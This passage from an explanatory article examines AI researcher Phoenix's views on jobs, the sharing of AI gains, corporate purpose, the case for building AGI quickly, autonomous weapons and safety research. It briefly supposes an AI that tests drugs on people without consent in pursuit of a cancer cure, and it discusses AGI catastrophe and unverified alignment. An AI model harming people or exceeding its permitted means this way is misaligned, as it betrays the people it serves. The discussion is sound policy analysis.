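Research on skills fits Phoenix's account of bank tellers better. In a separate study, the Burning Glass Institute found that demand was falling for skills AI can automate and rising for skills it makes more useful, often within the same job. Many jobs may now be where bank telling was in the 1990s, with machines doing part of the work and people doing more of the rest. Teller numbers have fallen since then, so this arrangement may not last.

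Phoenix's reassurance on PBS has held up better for manual workers than for office workers, because robots have lagged behind AI's reasoning and most office work doesn't need a robot.

Some forecasters expect much larger losses soon. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports on Anthropic's scenarios for three levels of disruption to the US job market. The loss in the title could come within four years. One in five of the jobs in the Burning Glass Institute's total would be about 6.4 million, more than four times the present gap. These scenarios depend on assumptions, so they carry less weight than the employment figures.

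### Sharing the gains

Gerson also asked Phoenix whether the benefits of the new technologies would go to an elite or to everyone. "If I have anything to do with it," he replied, they would be "broadly shared". He said many people working on AI felt strongly about spreading its benefits as widely as possible. He said Vicarious was trying much more to create a society in which all of humanity thrives than to make money. He thought the two aims were linked, because a thriving civilisation has economic value that a company can "capture" and build a business on.

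However, the gains a company keeps as profit don't go to its customers. How much it can keep depends largely on competition. If several companies sell similar AI systems, each has to keep its prices low, and most of the benefit reaches the public as cheaper goods and services. If one company owned the last invention and could use it to make all the later ones, nobody could undercut it, so Phoenix's argument for building AGI is also a reason to worry about who would own it.

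People could also share in the gains through wages, but there is some evidence that this isn't happening. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

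The cause of the fall is uncertain. It was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of the workforce, while top earners saw no significant change. Labour shortages after the pandemic had pushed up low wages especially fast, so some slowdown after 2023 was likely even without AI.

Governments could share the gains more deliberately. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that they should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education. He reasons that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. His plan would need taxes and public spending, so AI companies' good intentions would not be enough to carry it out.

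### What the company's legal form could secure

Vicarious did put its intentions into its legal form. Rusli (2014), in *Attempting to Code the Human Brain*, reports that the founders deliberately made it a flexible purpose corporation, which had to have a "civil purpose". She dates this to the company's founding in 2010, but California only introduced the form in 2012, so Vicarious must have adopted it later. ZDNet's remark that the company wasn't registered as a for-profit is also misleading, because a flexible purpose corporation can make profits and pay them to shareholders like any other company.

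Under this form, shareholders have much weaker grounds to sue directors who give up some profit for the stated purpose. Abandoning the purpose takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders. In the 2016 interview, Phoenix discussed Vicarious's decision to put social good ahead of investors' returns, and why more companies should do the same. The law allowed the directors to make that choice but didn't require it, and the public had no right to sue if they chose otherwise.

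The form could have mattered when Vicarious was sold. Suppose one buyer had offered $300 million and another had offered $200 million with a binding promise to license the technology cheaply to hospitals. An ordinary company's directors would have been under strong pressure to take the larger offer, while Vicarious's directors could have defended taking the smaller one if it served the company's purpose.

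Vicarious's corporate form could have little effect after the sale, because a company's purpose binds its own directors and doesn't pass to whoever buys the business. To bind Alphabet, Vicarious would have needed conditions in the sale contract, and the parties didn't disclose even the price. After the sale, Vicarious told visitors to its website that it and Intrinsic had a "shared mission", which a court could not enforce. The founders had told Rusli that they would never make or sell software for military attack drones. They could keep that promise while they ran the company, but it didn't bind a new owner.

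OpenAI had a stronger arrangement, with a non-profit parent in control and a cap on investors' returns, but even that could be changed. In a public letter in April 2025, AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block a planned restructuring, warning that it would remove most of the safeguards protecting OpenAI's charitable purpose (Weiss, 2026). The following month, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. The critics could appeal to the attorneys general because those officials supervise charities. Vicarious was not a charity, so no equivalent official could have stopped its shareholders if they had agreed to drop its purpose.

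Phoenix is also a member of Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. His profile there doesn't include the amount he pledged.

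## How he weighed the benefits against the dangers

Phoenix thought the lack of AGI was causing more harm than building it was likely to cause. He supported some research on AI safety and wanted laws against autonomous weapons, but he believed people had a duty to build AGI soon.

### The moral imperative

He put this most strongly to Heilbronner, in an undated podcast from his time at Vicarious. He said "we have a moral imperative to build this invention" because it would bring society tremendous benefits as soon as it existed. Every day without it, he said, a great many things go wrong that "really smart AIs" could help prevent.

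This argument is based on the harm that AGI would have prevented had it been built sooner. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or roughly 27,000 a day. If AGI would lead to a cure, each day's delay in building it could mean that many more deaths. The years of trials a cure would need don't weaken the argument much, because if AGI arrives a day late, the trials start and finish a day late too.

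But the argument leaves out the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, which could permanently destroy those benefits. Whether to wait depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that risk.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple model shows how these two quantities trade off. Suppose AGI would bring the same benefit every year until a fixed date 50 years from now, unless a catastrophe at the start permanently destroyed all of it. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build AGI now, and *r* the amount by which a one-year delay would cut that chance. Building now gives 50(1 − *p*) years of benefit on average, and waiting gives 49(1 − *p* + *r*). Waiting is better if

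*r* > (1 − *p*)/49.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay has to cut it by more than about 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. For small risks the threshold is close to 2 points, because one year is 2% of 50 years. If the risk is below 2%, even removing it completely would not justify a year's delay. Removing a 10% risk completely would justify a delay of up to five years.

These figures depend heavily on the fixed end date. If the benefits lasted for 1,000 years, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall to less than a tenth of a point. The model also includes only the loss of what AGI would have given people, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would end their ordinary lives too. If a year of ordinary life is worth as much as AGI would add to it, including that loss lowers the threshold at a 10% risk from 1.8 points to about 0.8.

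In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that civilisation could last for billions of years and support vast numbers of people, so a delay of a few years hardly matters by comparison. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That conclusion gives people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today.

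Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist and reaches a conclusion closer to Phoenix's. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If AGI could save all of them and a catastrophe would kill everyone, delaying AGI by a year would save more living people than would die during the delay only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Safety work might reduce the risk that quickly for a while and then slow down. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

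He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Researchers might learn little during a pause because they need powerful models to study. If a year of safety research had only a one-in-four chance of succeeding, success would have to cut a 10% risk by more than 7 percentage points to justify the wait. A company that paused alone might let a less careful rival go first, which would bring both the benefits and the danger forward again.

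A delay is therefore useful only if developers cooperate. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which include cooperation among developers to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards".

Phoenix's moral imperative makes sense on this model if the risk is very low or if waiting would not reduce it. He gave no figure for the risk in these interviews, but his remarks from 2015 and 2016 suggest he thought it was low.

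### Why he thought the danger was manageable

In August 2015 the World Economic Forum asked Phoenix about the singularity, the idea that AI might learn to improve itself and rapidly exceed human understanding. He didn't expect advances in AI to "catch the industry by surprise". He said people could write science fiction about AI rapidly becoming self-aware, but a lot more research on the fundamentals had to come first. This was a common view at the time. ZME Science cited a survey of 550 AI researchers, most of whom saw a 50% chance of human-level AI before 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

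Gradual progress would make AI safer, because developers could find faults in weak systems before building strong ones. But Phoenix expected the benefits to begin "the second" AGI existed, and he thought AI could help solve cancer in hours or days. Such a machine could presumably do harm just as quickly. Gradual progress can also be hard to predict, as Vicarious's wrong guesses about robots and neural networks show.

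He told the World Economic Forum that it was good to have scientists studying the dangers of AI, just as others studied asteroids and viruses that might cause deadly epidemics. But he objected to the "frequency and fervour" of the worry about AI in particular. He said AI was a small part of the many important safety problems.

Eight years later, many AI researchers made a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. They signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*).

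The asteroid comparison is weak. Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no similar record for AGI. Unlike an asteroid, AGI is also something companies are trying to build.

Phoenix told ZDNet in 2016 that early steam engines had inspired scare stories about engines "coming to life and taking over towns", and that DNA sequencing and nanotechnology had caused scares too. He said every new technology also had real risks, so its developers had to test that it was safe and behaved as they expected.

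Although steam engines never came to life, their boilers sometimes exploded, and an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,000 people in 1865. Engineers and lawmakers made boilers safer over several decades, partly by learning from such accidents. This history supports Phoenix if AI accidents are local and people can recover from them, but it is much less reassuring about an accident that nobody survives to learn from.

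### Autonomous weapons

Phoenix was much more worried about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. He told PBS in 2018 that they were "the worst idea I've heard in a long time". When Holmes mentioned a nuclear-armed drone deciding for itself where to drop its bomb, Phoenix said he wouldn't allow an autonomous drone to have a handgun or even a bow and arrow.

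His reason was that "your army becomes someone else's army" if they find a bug in your software, and nobody can write software without bugs. Gerson suggested planning for the vulnerability. Phoenix replied that this was impossible, and that someone would find a way to hack the drones and kill people who had probably done nothing wrong.

The argument is strong because copies of a program share its bugs. An enemy who finds a way into one drone may gain control of all 10,000 that run the same software, whereas bribing a soldier gains only that soldier. However, hackers could also take over a drone that a person steers by radio. An autonomous drone with no radio link might even be harder to hack, although its owners could not call it back.

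Software in weapons can also kill the wrong people without enemy interference. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines several military accidents, including a US warship's downing of an Iranian airliner and Patriot missile attacks on friendly forces in Iraq in 2003. It traces part of the risk to how procurement officials and contractors chose to develop the software.

Newer weapons may be even harder to make safe. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains, the Patriot follows fixed rules, so engineers can trace why it did something. Developers instead train machine-learning systems on data, and even if the code has no bugs, they can't reliably predict what the systems will do in conditions unlike those in training.

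Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes his concern as "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards". A ban on autonomous weapons would not address this, because a person would still be giving the order.

Phoenix wanted laws against autonomous weapons, which went further than the Asilomar principle that countries should avoid an arms race in them. He also told PBS that government should "absolutely" have a role in regulating AI. He said that people can cook with fire or get burned by it, and that society needs good standards and agreements about the abuse of technology. He didn't say what rules should apply to AGI.

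Governments have not followed his advice. United Nations talks on limiting autonomous weapons had stalled by 2020, with the US, the UK, China and Russia opposed to a ban, according to Fortune (2020). The US Army has since funded tests of the Bullfrog, a machine gun that aims at drones and shoots them by itself, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* (2025). Phoenix's objection seems to apply even to this weapon, because a hacker could turn it on people.

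Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks there is a greater danger than people arming AI. In a debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, he accepted that arming AI raises real issues, but said humanity isn't dangerous "because somebody else gave us guns". People worked out for themselves how to make guns, and a machine smarter than any human might do something similar.

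Phoenix's comparison with fire doesn't address this danger, because fire has no goals. His point that AGI would not need anger or vengefulness doesn't address it either, because an AI could do harm without them. For example, an AI whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible might test drugs on people without their consent.

### Safety research

Preventing such behaviour is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Phoenix supported alignment research early. In January 2015, he and his Vicarious co-founder were among the first 70 or so people to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The signatories agreed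 that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", called safety research "important and timely" and said there were concrete research directions to pursue "today".

Phoenix sounded less urgent when he spoke to ZDNet the next year. He said AI might at some point be something "we need to spend more time ensuring the safety of", but that the research was at a very early stage. The two positions are compatible if he thought a modest amount of safety research was enough for now.

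He had a reasonable case for waiting. In 2016 nobody knew what kind of AI they would have to make safe, and safety methods designed for Vicarious's brain-inspired systems might have been of little use for language models. But some early work did prove useful for them. In 2017 Paul Christiano, another signatory of the letter, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Developers later used this method to make chatbots more helpful.

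Ten years after Phoenix's remark, AI is far more capable, but developers still can't show reliably that their models are aligned. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's evidence for its claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

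This is a problem for Phoenix's advice to test a technology until it behaves as expected, because the tests are not yet good enough. It also gives developers less reason to postpone safety work, since models' limited abilities will protect people less as the models improve.

The Future of Life Institute is now much further from Phoenix's position than it was in 2015. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A ban with no end date could forfeit very large benefits. On the 50-year model, with a 10% risk, a ban of more than five years would lose more than it saved, even if it removed the risk completely. If the benefits lasted 1,000 years, the ban could run for up to 100 years before the losses outweighed the gains.

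### His talks at Fifty Years

Phoenix's firm now describes AI safety as an urgent problem. When Fifty Years announced him as a partner, it wrote about advancing AI's "core capabilities" and did not mention safety or alignment. By 2025 it was recruiting AI researchers to 5050, its free programme for scientists who want to start companies, warning that "Safety isn't keeping up". It blamed market forces that reward companies for releasing models faster. On the same page it told applicants that "every delayed solution can cost real lives", which is close to Phoenix's moral imperative.

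*Fifty Years Requests for Startups*, a forum post from September 2025, lists five kinds of safety company the firm wanted to fund. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes them in detail. One would monitor large groups of AI agents, and another would help developers see and adjust what happens inside a model. A third would build data centres secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing models. A fourth would give outside researchers controlled access to models, and the fifth would test how chatbots treat people in distress.

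These companies could make AI safer without delaying it, which should appeal to anyone who thinks delay leads to deaths. But if the market rewards speed over safety, as the firm believes, AI developers may not buy enough of what these companies sell.

Phoenix gave an online talk, the Aligned AI Future Series' *Building An Aligned AI Future*, on choosing what to build "as we race toward AGI". He also gave a talk called "What to Build in the Age of AI" at an MIT event that took place by December 2025 (Aligned AI Future Series' *Build an Aligned AI Future*). He was on the programme with the same title for a Stanford event that took place by March 2026. The exact dates are uncertain, and there seem to be no public recordings.

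The organisers' descriptions of his talks are a poor guide to his views on safety. They promoted the online talk by saying that the world needed more founders building "a safe and aligned AI future". Fifty Years' *What to Build*, the listing for another Stanford talk, has the same four topics, including which things will gain or lose value on the way to AGI and which physical bottlenecks will remain, but doesn't mention safety. The closest thing to a statement on alignment under his own name is the title of a talk, "Aligning organics" ("organics" probably means people), which he gave at Fifty Years' *Fractal Alignment*, a day about aligning "ourselves, our teams, and our AIs".

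The talks therefore show at most a change of emphasis. Phoenix said in 2016 that AI might one day need more safety work, so he could support such work now without changing his mind about the moral imperative to build AGI.
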